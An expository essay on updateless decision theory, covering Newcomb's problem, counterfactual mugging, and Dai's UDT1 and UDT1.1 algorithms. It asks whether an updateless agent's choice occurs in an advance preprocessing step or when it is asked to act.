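# When an updateless agent chooses: in advance, or when it is asked to act

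## Predicted programs and updateless decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what outcome each option will bring. In the textbook procedure, the agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Updateless decision theory (UDT) leaves out the update. An updateless agent finds the complete plan of responses that looks best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything, then does what that plan prescribes for its situation. Wei Dai (2009) proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky (2016) credits Dai and Vladimir Nesov as joint inventors.

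The two procedures lead to the same action for most everyday choices. They lead to different actions when something else in the world responds to what the agent would do. The standard thought experiments therefore involve a predictor, often called Omega, that sets the payoffs according to what it expects the agent to do.

### The agent as a program

Dai starts with an agent that is a program with source code S. The program receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, which is the agent's action. S determines the output for every input, including inputs the program never receives.

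A policy is the full table of those responses, listing one action for each possible observation. An agent that will see a coin land heads or tails and can answer "pay" or "refuse" has four possible policies: pay on both, refuse on both, pay on heads only, or pay on tails only. With n possible observations and m actions, there are m to the power n policies, so the number of policies grows very fast as observations are added. A deterministic program has exactly one policy, but many programs can have the same policy. For example, one program might read its answers from a stored list while another works out each answer when asked.

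Prediction is possible because the agent is part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside through a controller, with an agent that sits inside its environment and is made of the same stuff. Other parts of the environment can examine this agent or contain copies of it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336, although neither display causes the other. This link is a logical dependence, which holds by logic and needs no signal between the two machines. The predictor does not need the agent's own code, since, as Dai observes, it can use a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S. A predictor that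 makes occasional mistakes is still linked to the agent, but more weakly.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) first published it. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents.

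Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever kind of agent it faces. A one-boxer gets the million whenever the predictor is right and nothing otherwise, so one-boxers average

p × 1,000,000.

A two-boxer gets only $1,000 when the predictor is right and $1,001,000 when it is wrong, so two-boxers average

p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000.

The two averages are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, that is, at p = 0.5005.

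| Accuracy p | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers are therefore richer on average even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure prize. If the larger prize were only ten times the sure one, the threshold would be 0.55, as Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Nozick supposed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this and notes that many later discussions use 90 percent.

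The two main schools disagree about whether these averages should guide the agent in front of the boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each act by what it is evidence for. In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), an EDT agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the agent does a. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so the EDT agent calculates as in the table and takes one box whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

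Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks each act a by E(U(a)), the expected utility if something outside the system set the act to a and left unchanged everything the act does not affect. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this as surgery on a causal diagram, which means cutting the arrows that lead into the action, fixing its value, and following the consequences forward. The contents of the opaque box are upstream of the cut, so fixing the action does not change them. If the agent assigns probability q to the box being full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, so the CDT agent takes both boxes however good the predictor is.

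CDT has a respectable reason for ignoring what an act is merely evidence of. Imagine a lesion that causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. A smoker has reason to fear that she has the lesion, but giving up cigarettes will not remove it. Simple EDT tells her to abstain anyway, and most philosophers regard that as a mistake. Defenders of CDT think one-boxing is the same mistake. They argue that Newcomb's predictor happens to reward irrational people, so the fact that two-boxers end up with less money does not show that two-boxing is irrational.

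Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for a predicted action, so any agent that predictably takes one box gets the money, however it reasons. They contrast this with a dilemma that pays only those who choose the alphabetically first option because it is alphabetically first, which would penalize agents for how they reason. The reply does not by itself refute CDT, since a causal theorist can accept all of it and still argue that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000. It does make CDT look awkward, because a CDT agent would gladly bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction but takes both boxes afterwards.

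Neal insists that participants must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Earlier deliberation could causally influence the prediction, and the two theories would then no longer conflict. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn held in 2011 that the participant's decision predates the prediction even if she has never considered the question, since thinking about it only reveals a view she already had. Neal objects that people do change their minds on reflection.

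His own recommendation depends on how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns, such as how people with a similar background have chosen, he recommends taking both boxes. If it runs a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, she cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Even CDT then favours taking only one box. Programs are much easier to simulate than people, because anyone who has a program's source code can run it.

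### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) chooses after learning what the predictor did. The predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands on one side, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands on the other, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. Omega is honest, and the game will never recur. The agent first hears of the game when Omega appears, says that the coin landed on the losing side, and asks for the money.

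Dai wrote the same situation as a short world program, a description of the world as code that calls the agent's code. (His heads is Nesov's tails; what follows uses Dai's labels.) The agent's balance starts at 100. If the coin shows heads, the world program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if the output is "give $100". If the coin shows tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads", and adds 10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Each side of the coin has weight 0.5. With a perfect predictor the balances are these:

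| Response to heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Paying is better by 4,950 on average, the figure Nesov also reached. Paying can still be better if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Refusing saves 100 in half the cases, an average of 50. Each percentage point by which a disposition to pay raises the chance of a favourable prediction is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000, also 50. The policy of paying is therefore better if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

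Suppose the agent sees heads and updates its beliefs, so that the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 1 and the probability of tails falls to 0. Paying leaves a balance of 0 and refusing leaves 100, so the agent refuses. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing in the usual version of the problem, where the agent is sure that it is not a simulation inside Omega. EDT treats actions as evidence, but once the agent is certain of heads, paying is not evidence of any prize. A CDT or EDT agent would have endorsed paying if someone had asked it before Omega made any prediction.

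Readers of Nesov's essay disagreed about whether to pay. One defender of paying asked them to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega told them it would have given them $10,000 had it not predicted that they would refuse to pay. Anyone who heard that would wish to be the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. A sceptic answered that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed, and that giving away $100 now gains nothing. Both are correct, but the defender evaluates the payment using the probabilities from before the coin toss, while the sceptic uses the probabilities from after it.

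### What "updateless" means

Those starting probabilities are the prior. In UDT, the prior covers not only coins and boxes but also mathematical facts the agent has not worked out. Dai's agent needs probabilities for such facts because it must estimate what Omega's prediction code will output, which is a question about a computation.

Write P(w) for the prior probability of a world w, and U(w, π) for the utility that results in w if the agent's policy is π. An updateless agent favours the policy that maximises

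the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × U(w, π).

An agent that updates replaces P(w) with P(w | o), the probability of world w given its observation o, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility across the worlds that remain. According to AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the essential difference is that an updateless agent maximises expected utility without first conditioning on what it has seen. Dai's algorithm for doing this has two versions. UDT1 looks for the best output for the input received, and UDT1.1 looks for the best whole policy.

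Despite its name, an updateless agent uses its observations, because they determine which row of the table it acts on. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent must state the probability that it will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The policy with the best average score is to report the share of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner would give the same forecast at every draw.

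The urn and the mugging differ in what their payoffs depend on. With the urn, the score for each forecast depends only on the agent's answer to the history it actually sees. The sum over worlds therefore splits into separate parts, one for each observation, and the best answer within each part is the same whether or not the agent rescales the probabilities first. In the mugging, the payoff in the tails world depends on how the agent would respond to heads. An agent that sees heads and drops the tails world from its calculation also drops the 10,000 that its response to heads controls. Yudkowsky similarly holds that updateless theories suit problems in which the payoff may depend on the agent's behaviour under any input, whether or not that input arrives.

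Comparing policies is not enough by itself. An agent that saw heads and set the probability of heads to 1 before comparing policies would still score "pay on heads" at 0 and "refuse on heads" at 100. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that, to act as it would ideally have committed to act, an agent must evaluate its decision rule and also stop conditioning on its observations.

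The results also depend heavily on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's essay invented a rival being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega and nothing to agents that would pay. Let r be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − r that of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − r) exceeds 10,000 × r, so r must be below about 0.33. Someone who thinks the two beings are equally likely should refuse. An agent that has just met Omega is supposed to keep using the old value of r, even though it now knows that Omega is real. Some commenters found this hard to accept.

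AlephNeil remarks that, intuitively, what an agent ought to do should not depend on whether it considers the matter from afar or in the moment. UDT meets this condition by having the agent follow the policy that is best when judged from afar. The agent can identify that policy before it observes anything, but it still has to answer when Omega asks it to pay. This leaves open whether the agent chooses when it identifies the policy or when it answers Omega.

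## The argument that the choice is made in a preprocessing step

The case for the earlier moment comes from a 2014 discussion thread on LessWrong. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res) had criticised CDT with a game he called the mirror token trade. Two players in separate rooms each hold a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player. Each must decide, without communicating, whether to give the token away. If the other player gives with probability p, giving earns 200p on average and keeping earns 300p + 100(1 − p), which is 200p + 100. Keeping is better by $100 whatever p is, so a CDT agent keeps its token.

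In the mirror version, the other player is an exact copy of the agent. Both must make the same move, so they end up with $200 each or $100 each. The CDT agent still keeps its token because it treats the copy's move as independent of its own.

One commenter turned this into an offer. You pay $150 to submit a program that outputs "give" or "keep", the organiser runs it against itself, and you receive the first copy's winnings. You make $50 if the program gives and lose $50 if it keeps. Here you clearly make your choice when you pick the program, before it runs. The preprocessing argument treats an updateless agent as someone who submits a program and then becomes it.

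### Three steps

Another commenter under *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* found UDT hard to reconcile with the rule that causes come before their effects. If taking one box now somehow accounts for the million that Omega put there earlier, the act seems to reach into the past. The commenter proposed a sequence of events in which nothing of the kind happens:

1. The agent can read and rewrite its own source code, and it suspects that it will meet predictors. It works out which responses would maximise expected utility in such problems, and rewrites its code to give those responses.
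2. Omega scans the code, or simulates it, and fills the boxes accordingly.
3. Omega presents the boxes. The agent has already settled what to do, so it takes one box at once and leaves with a million dollars.

A causal diagram of this story needs three variables: the agent's code, Omega's prediction and the agent's act. Arrows run from the code to the prediction and to the act. No arrow connects the prediction and the act, so changing only the act does not change the prediction. If the agent changes its code before the scan, both change. Changing the code is rational even under CDT, because the prediction is then an effect of what the agent does.

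An agent that had skipped the rewriting, or had rewritten itself to do something else, would have ended up poorer in step three, so it seemed to the commenter that "all real choice, that is examining of alternatives and picking one wisely" happens in step one. This is a much stronger claim than that agents should prepare for predictors, because it means that the agent acts in step three without comparing alternatives. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding similarly, saying that the later self simply carries out the plan and no longer makes a decision from its own information and goals.

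### Choosing a treatment regime

The commenter described step one as picking the "optimal treatment regime", a term from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would happen if someone intervened. A treatment regime is a rule that assigns a treatment to every possible patient history. Suppose a blood test comes back high or low, and a doctor can treat the patient or wait. There are four regimes: always treat, never treat, treat only if the result is high, and treat only if it is low. These have the same form as the four policies open to an agent that will see a coin land.

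Let L be the test result, A the treatment given and Y the patient's health afterwards. For a regime g, the average outcome if everyone followed it is

the sum, over all results l, of P(L = l) × E(Y | L = l, A = g(l)).

This is a simple case of the g-formula, which the statistician James Robins devised. A researcher can calculate the sum for each regime and recommend the one with the highest value. The doctor then looks at the test result and gives the treatment that the regime assigns to it. The researcher does all the comparing before any patient arrives.

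The formula is valid only under an assumption called conditional ignorability, which requires that treated and untreated patients with the same test result had the same prospects to begin with. The sum then splits by test result, as it splits by observation in Dai's urn example, so a doctor who worked out the best treatment only after seeing the result would prescribe what the researcher recommended. A comment in the same thread points out that UDT reduces to CDT for ordinary problems like this.

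Newcomb's problem breaks the assumption that a rule affects the payoff only through the act, as a treatment rule does. Omega also reads the agent's rule and fills the box accordingly. The remedy is to add this second route to the diagram and choose the best rule for the whole diagram. That rule is one-boxing, and the agent chooses it for its consequences, all of which come after the choice.

The analogy is less helpful about who does the choosing, because the researcher and the doctor are different people, while an updateless agent has to select a rule for the same program that is doing the selecting. A CDT supporter in the thread suspected that this made the idea of choice circular. One reply cited Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation which guarantees that a program can contain and use a description of its own source code. Such a program could hold a diagram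 of the world with a gap wherever its own code belongs. It would find the mapping from inputs to outputs that does best when placed in every gap, then rewrite itself to produce those outputs without repeating the analysis.

The same answer adds that the complication disappears if the problem is only to choose a mapping, without assuming that the mapping represents the agent's own code. That is true, and it makes the mathematics much easier. But showing that one mapping is best does not show that anyone selected it before Omega's scan, because a mapping does not specify when it is chosen.

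### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Omega fills the boxes according to what the agent's code will output when it receives Newcomb's problem as input.
2. Nothing the agent does after the scan alters the contents.
3. Before the scan, the agent compares possible responses and rewrites its code to give the best one.
4. When the boxes arrive, the rewritten code outputs that response without comparing anything again.
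5. A choice occurs only where an agent examines alternatives and picks one on its merits.

Therefore the whole of the choice occurs before the scan.

The two premises about Omega explain why the agent should do its rewriting early, but the conclusion follows from the other three alone. The fifth premise is a definition, and at least one opponent in the thread used nearly the same one. This opponent took "making a decision" to mean evaluating the outcomes of different actions and selecting an action on that basis, but held that this happens when the source code runs.

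The argument therefore depends on premise 4, that the agent compares nothing when the boxes arrive. This is true by construction of an agent that has replaced its reasoning with a stored answer, but false of a program that works out the case for one-boxing only when it sees the boxes. Both programs have the same policy, and Omega would give both the million if it could predict them equally well. To establish a conclusion about UDT in general, the argument would have to show that all updateless agents use stored answers. Other participants denied that they do, arguing that nothing need be computed beforehand and that the three steps describe a CDT agent modifying itself.

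### Codes that Omega rewards

The commenter defended the need for step one by dividing an agent's possible source codes into two sets. Set A contains the codes that Omega rewards. An agent with one of these codes takes one box, and Omega can tell from the code that it will. Set B contains all the others.

Set B therefore includes some one-boxers. Suppose Omega fills the box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing within a time limit. An agent whose reasoning is too complicated for Omega to find a proof in time might take one box and find it empty. An agent that tries to simulate Omega while deliberating runs a similar risk, because Omega is also trying to simulate the agent. One commenter also considered an Omega that rewards only unconditional one-boxing, which would exclude agents that consult a source of randomness. The usual thought experiment avoids most of these complications by assuming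 that Omega has enough computing power to simulate the agent, that the agent cannot simulate Omega, and that the agent's program eventually halts.

An agent may start outside set A because it has learned causal decision theory or because its programmers were careless. The commenter held that such an agent has to "grow up" and move its code from B to A before Omega appears. It need not install the final answer straight away, since it could first rewrite itself into a program that will do the rewriting later.

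That concession creates a problem for the deadline. According to another comment in the exchange, an Omega that examines the code before any preprocessing will still put the million in the box if it can prove that the agent will later rewrite itself to one-box. But then the original code already meets the definition of set A, because the agent will take one box and Omega can tell, so the agent doesn't need to move. An agent that starts in B can reach A only through something that could not be foreseen from its code, such as a programmer installing a patch or a persuasive argument from outside.

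To succeed, an agent must be in set A when Omega examines it, though this is close to being true by definition. But not every successful agent got there by an earlier choice. Some have suitable code from the start, perhaps because a programmer wrote it that way.

### The regress

The CDT supporter raised a more basic difficulty. Two agents that run the same code must also preprocess in the same way, or their later acts would not be linked. The result of the preprocessing must then depend on deeper code that existed before step one. If that code settles how the agent will rewrite itself, step one is just as fixed as step three.

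A deterministic program might spend Monday comparing one-boxing with two-boxing, rewrite itself that evening, and meet Omega on Wednesday. Given its code and inputs on Monday, it could not have rewritten itself differently. So if a fixed outcome rules out choice on Wednesday, it rules out choice on Monday too. One could attribute the choice to whoever wrote Monday's code, but the same question arises about the programmer, which leads to the wider dispute about determinism and free will.

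The reply in the thread was that Omega fills the boxes according to what the agent will do when it receives Newcomb's problem as input. The preprocessing code matters only insofar as Omega needs it to prove that the agent will one-box. Omega only needs the program, as it now stands, to take one box if it receives this input.

This seems right as an account of who gets the money. Once Omega has established that the agent has the property, it need not trace the agent's history back to a first undetermined decision. The regress therefore doesn't undermine the three-step story as a description of events.

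But the reply does not address the objection, which was about where the choice is made. It even makes step one look less important. If only the conditional property matters, a program that acquired it through careful comparison has no advantage over one whose programmer typed in "take one box", or one that will derive the answer on Wednesday. The reply also gives no reason to count Monday's fixed computation as a choice but not Wednesday's.

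A supporter of the preprocessing view can still appeal to the definition of choice as comparison. Monday's computation compares two options and Wednesday's does not, so Monday's is the choice even though the code determined both. This position is consistent, but its supporter can no longer argue that step three is not a choice because its outcome was already fixed. Whether a given agent chooses early then depends on when its program compares the options.

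### Choice as what the predictor cannot foresee

A comment under a later LessWrong essay on dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's preferences change so that its later self undoes its earlier plans, gives a different account of the distinction. The commenter writes that CDT and UDT usually differ in when they place a "compatibilist equivalent" of libertarian free will. Libertarian free will is the power to have chosen otherwise with the entire past unchanged. The commenter's weaker equivalent is some unpredictability within the universe that even Newcomb's predictor cannot overcome, perhaps because of limits on what anyone can compute.

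"Fixed" is therefore defined relative to Omega. If the unpredictable event comes after the boxes are filled, Omega can only guess, and CDT's advice to take both boxes is correct, but this contradicts the stipulation that Omega predicts well. If the event comes before the scan and settles the agent's code, Omega can read the result and respond to it. The agent then does best to settle on one-boxing, as in the three-step account.

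On this view the regress is harmless as long as Omega cannot see past step one. Monday's code may determine how the program rewrites itself, but if Omega first looks on Tuesday, Monday's comparison still counts as open. If Omega had instead read the code on Sunday and proved what would follow, the choice would have been open only before Sunday. The date of the choice would then depend on how much Omega knows, even if the agent ran exactly the same computation in both cases, which is awkward for anyone who thinks of choosing as something the agent does.

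The commenter also suggested dropping the language of decisions and asking which agents end up with higher utility. In Newcomb's problem, predictable one-boxers clearly do. But comparing utilities cannot show when they choose, because an agent that stored its answer on Monday and one that works it out on Wednesday both get the million.

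## What the updateless algorithms compute, and in what order

Dai defined UDT1, which compares outputs, and UDT1.1, which compares whole policies. The definitions are precise enough to show when each algorithm makes its comparison, so we can use them to test the premise that an updateless agent compares nothing when the boxes arrive.

### UDT1

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers how the program S should pick its output for an input X. He asks what would follow if S returned Y rather than some other output Z. Running S would not settle which output it should pick, because the question is what S ought to be.

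Some consequences are direct. Any program that calls S on X receives Y instead of Z, which can change the rest of that program's run. Others come through logical dependence. For example, a program's run would also change if it called a subroutine that returns only the first bit of S's output.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The programmer gives S a list of world programs and a utility function over the ways they might run.
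2. S receives the input X.
3. It finds the places where the world programs call S on X, or run something logically tied to that call.
4. For each possible output Y, a subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" estimates how likely each possible run of the world programs would be if S returned Y on X.
5. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that run and adds up the products, which gives the expected utility of Y.
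6. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

All the comparing comes after X has arrived. The programmer has supplied preferences and a method of estimation, but no answers.

The algorithm does not set a world program's probability to zero just because the program never calls S on X. If such a program is also logically independent of S's output, it adds the same amount to the total for every possible output, so S can ignore it. The tails world in counterfactual mugging does depend logically on the output, so it stays in the calculation.

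Most of the difficulty lies in step 4. Dai did not know how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not worked out, and he assumed a subroutine that does. He also described the search as brute force only for simplicity.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short note from 2011, wrote out both algorithms with every set and function defined. For UDT1, the expected utility of output Y on input X is

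EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

E is a list of execution histories, one for each world program. An execution history is a complete record of how a program runs. U(E) is the utility of the world programs running as E describes. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs run this way if the algorithm returns Y on X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. McAllister points out that M does not need full access to the world programs' source code, only enough knowledge to estimate these probabilities.

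### The two-copy game

Dai's 2009 definition of UDT1 chooses the output for each input separately, although he had often described UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then applying it to the input. He had assumed that the separate choices would form a good policy, because each run of the algorithm takes account of its logical links to the others. In 2010 he published a counterexample to this assumption.

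Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and must answer A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The agent cares about the total, which is either $20 or $0.

Copy 1 runs UDT1 and has to estimate what S(1) = A implies about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and both outputs appear to be worth 0. If it implies S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and both outputs appear to be worth 20. The copy is indifferent in either case, so it might as well answer A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also answers A, so the copies get nothing.

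UDT1.1 puts the input aside, works out what would follow from each policy it could implement, and picks the best. Only then does it apply that policy to its input. Here there are four policies:

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | A | A | 0 |
| S2 | B | B | 0 |
| S3 | A | B | 20 |
| S4 | B | A | 20 |

S3 and S4 are tied. If the rule is to take whichever comes first in the list, both copies select S3, so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. The same rule gave both copies the same output under UDT1, because UDT1 broke the tie between individual outputs. UDT1.1 breaks the tie between complete policies, and the policy both copies select assigns them different outputs.

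Several readers thought the game was trivial, since it is natural to pair 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that the right answer was easy to find, but that it was hard to design an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other problem it might face. Another reader noted that even policy selection relies on a shared ordering. If two agents with different source code received a spade and a club as labels, they might list the policies in different orders and break the tie differently, which exact copies would not do.

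A game from a later LessWrong discussion has only one best policy, so it needs no tie-break. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two buttons each, and an experimenter tells each of them which button to press. Their instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Suppose Alice runs a version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove. If she is told to press button 1, she looks for a proof of what she will win if everyone with that instruction complies. But Bob may have received the other instruction, and the payoff also depends on how he responds to it. UDT1.1 can evaluate the policy "press whichever button the experimenter names", which specifies a response to each instruction and wins each player $500.

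Another participant was not convinced that UDT1 would fail here. Obeying is worth 500 rather than 100 if the other player obeys, and 100 rather than 0 if not. UDT1 would therefore obey if its mathematical intuition treated the other player's response as independent.

Treating the other response as independent can still lead to a poor result. Suppose the two copies get a total of 100 if both answer A, 200 if both answer B, and nothing if they differ. If each copy is sure the other will answer A, each does best to answer A too, and they get 100. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing its answer alone. UDT1.1 compares the four policies and finds that answering B on both inputs yields 200.

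### McAllister's formula for UDT1.1

For UDT1.1, McAllister replaces the separate input and output with a policy f:

EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E).

The set I contains each policy f that the algorithm might be implementing, given its information. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs run as E describes if the algorithm implements f. E and U mean what they did before. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest EU, which McAllister calls f*, and on input X it returns f*(X).

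The two-copy game has one world program, which runs the agent once on input 1 and once on input 2. AB denotes the execution history in which copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, and likewise for AA, BA and BB. A policy specifies both answers, so it makes one history certain. M(S3, AB) = 1 and M(S3, ·) = 0 for the other three histories, so EU(S3) = 1 × 20 = 20. Copy 1 no longer has to estimate what its own answer implies about copy 2.

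### Whether UDT1 could have won

Nesov doubted in 2010 that the game required policy selection. He thought each copy could decide for itself and treat the other copy as part of its environment. He thought Dai was wrong to assume that the two possible answers were symmetric. Copy 1 will actually give only one of them, he argued, so supposing that it gives the other is inconsistent, and the consequences need not mirror those of the actual answer. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

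McAllister then showed that a suitable mathematical intuition would do it. His example makes each copy certain of what would follow from each of its answers:

| | If it answers A | If it answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 expects | AB, worth 20 | BB, worth 0 |
| Copy 2 expects | AA, worth 0 | AB, worth 20 |

Copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and they get the 20. The agent is still running UDT1, because each copy compares only its own outputs.

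Nesov called this cheating, because by picking the right mathematical intuition for each problem, one could "prove" that some UDT1 agent gets it right, or that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice. McAllister responded with three general conditions. The intuition must be certain about what follows from each output. Each copy must receive the utility it expects. And if someone forced one copy to give its other answer, the result must be what the intuition predicted for that answer.

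Each of the four cells in the table could hold either of two histories, so 16 intuitions satisfy the condition of certainty. McAllister worked through them and found that only two also meet the other conditions. One is the intuition above, and the other is its mirror image, which produces BA. Both intuitions win, and none of the conditions specifies which answers are correct, so the result was a real reply to Nesov's objection.

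But the conditions don't determine which of the two remaining options to use, and McAllister suggested that the agent's builder could use alphabetical order. Nesov objected that nobody can choose what a mathematical intuition concludes about a particular game. It is supposed to be a general procedure for reasoning about programs, and its estimates should change as it gets more time to compute. If nothing in the problem shows which answer the other copy will give, it should be uncertain, although a slight lean might be enough to decide the agent's answer. He is right that a slight lean can decide one copy's answer. If copy 1 thinks there is a 51 percent chance that copy 2 will answer B, then answering A is worth 10.2 and answering B is worth 9.8. But copy 2 would have to lean the other way and expect A from copy 1. If each copy thinks the other is slightly more likely to answer B, both answer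 A.

The two men largely agreed that a full solution would require a formal theory that leads a builder to construct a UDT1 agent that wins. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough for other games. They are not enough for the game that pays 100 if both copies answer A and 200 if both answer B. An intuition that makes each copy certain the other will answer A meets all three conditions, yet both copies then answer A and get only 100.

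UDT1 can therefore win the two-copy game, but only if its mathematical intuition already coordinates the copies. In McAllister's example, the builder coordinates them by installing that intuition rather than its mirror image. The builder has in effect selected S3 in advance, even though each copy later compares A with B.

Nesov also made a remark that favours the earlier moment. He wrote that it is clear how an agent that has not yet observed its number controls both later copies, but far from clear how a copy that has seen 1 can control a copy that has seen 2. Dai's instructions for UDT1.1 begin when the input arrives, but Nesov described the solution as deciding in advance, which is a natural way to think about it.

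### Independence from the input and priority in time

McAllister gives the steps of UDT1.1 in a different order from Dai. In Dai's version, the algorithm receives X, puts it aside, finds the best policy and returns that policy's output for X. In McAllister's version, the algorithm first finds the best policy, f*, through "a calculation that does not depend on any input", and returns f*(X) once X arrives. Both versions return the same output because X does not appear in the formula for EU(f), the expected utility of a policy f.

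Dai's 2010 revision requires the algorithm to ignore the input X while it ranks the policies, but the algorithm can finish the ranking after X arrives. A calculation that does not depend on an input can be done before or after the input is available.

Computing early would not have repaired UDT1 either. Suppose an agent runs UDT1 on inputs 1 and 2 before Omega copies it, and stores the answers. By the symmetric reasoning above, it stores A for both. The copies later look up their answers and get nothing. What matters in this game is whether the agent compares outputs or policies:

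| | Computed in advance | Computed when the input arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Compares outputs one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Compares whole policies | 20 | 20 |

The two distinctions are easy to confuse. In 2024, a reader commenting on a LessWrong essay about a variant called UDT1.01 said he had understood from Dai's original posts that UDT precomputes the best policy by definition. The essay's author replied that the 2009 post contains nothing about precomputing a policy, and that Dai added policy optimisation later. Dai then quoted his own account of the change, and the reader accepted the correction.

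The correction is right about which version compares policies, but it does not settle when the agent constructs its policy. The essay describes UDT1.1 as constructing a policy "at the start of time" and then following it. This description helps explain the standpoint from which the agent evaluates policies, but a program that constructs the policy only when it needs an answer satisfies Dai's definition equally well.

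### Table, search and proof

A programmer could implement UDT1.1 in at least three ways. One program finds the best policy in advance, stores it as a table, and looks up the entry for input X when X arrives. Another stores nothing and runs the full search each time an input arrives. A third tries to prove what the best policy prescribes for X without working out what it prescribes for other inputs. If all three work correctly and break ties in the same way, they have the same policy.

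Nearly all the computation goes into finding the policy, while storing it and looking up an entry take very little. Suppose the input is a string of ten bits and two actions are available. There are then 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits, and no computer could check them one at a time. One more bit of input would square that number. The finished table needs only one bit for each input, or 128 bytes. Searching in advance does not make the search any smaller, but it saves the program from repeating it.

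A proof of a single entry can avoid most of this work if the problem splits into separate parts, one for each observation. Dai's urn problem does, so an agent can find the best answer to one observation and ignore the rest. With 1,024 inputs and two actions, such a problem needs two evaluations for one entry and 2,048 for the whole table. If the payoffs followed no pattern, an agent would generally have to find the best policy before it could know any entry.

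When policies tie for best, the proof has to take the tie-breaking rule into account. In the two-copy game, copy 1 cannot prove that every best policy answers A on input 1, because S4 is one of the best policies and answers B. It has to prove how the first best policy in the agreed order answers.

A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a decision rule very close to the single-entry method, which another reader called "pass the buck" decision theory. When the program receives an input X, it supposes that its creator had enough time and computing power to build a giant table with the best output for every input. It works out what the entry for X would be and returns that, although nobody has ever built the table. A program that follows this rule pays in counterfactual mugging, because a creator who wrote the table before the coin toss would have wanted it to pay.

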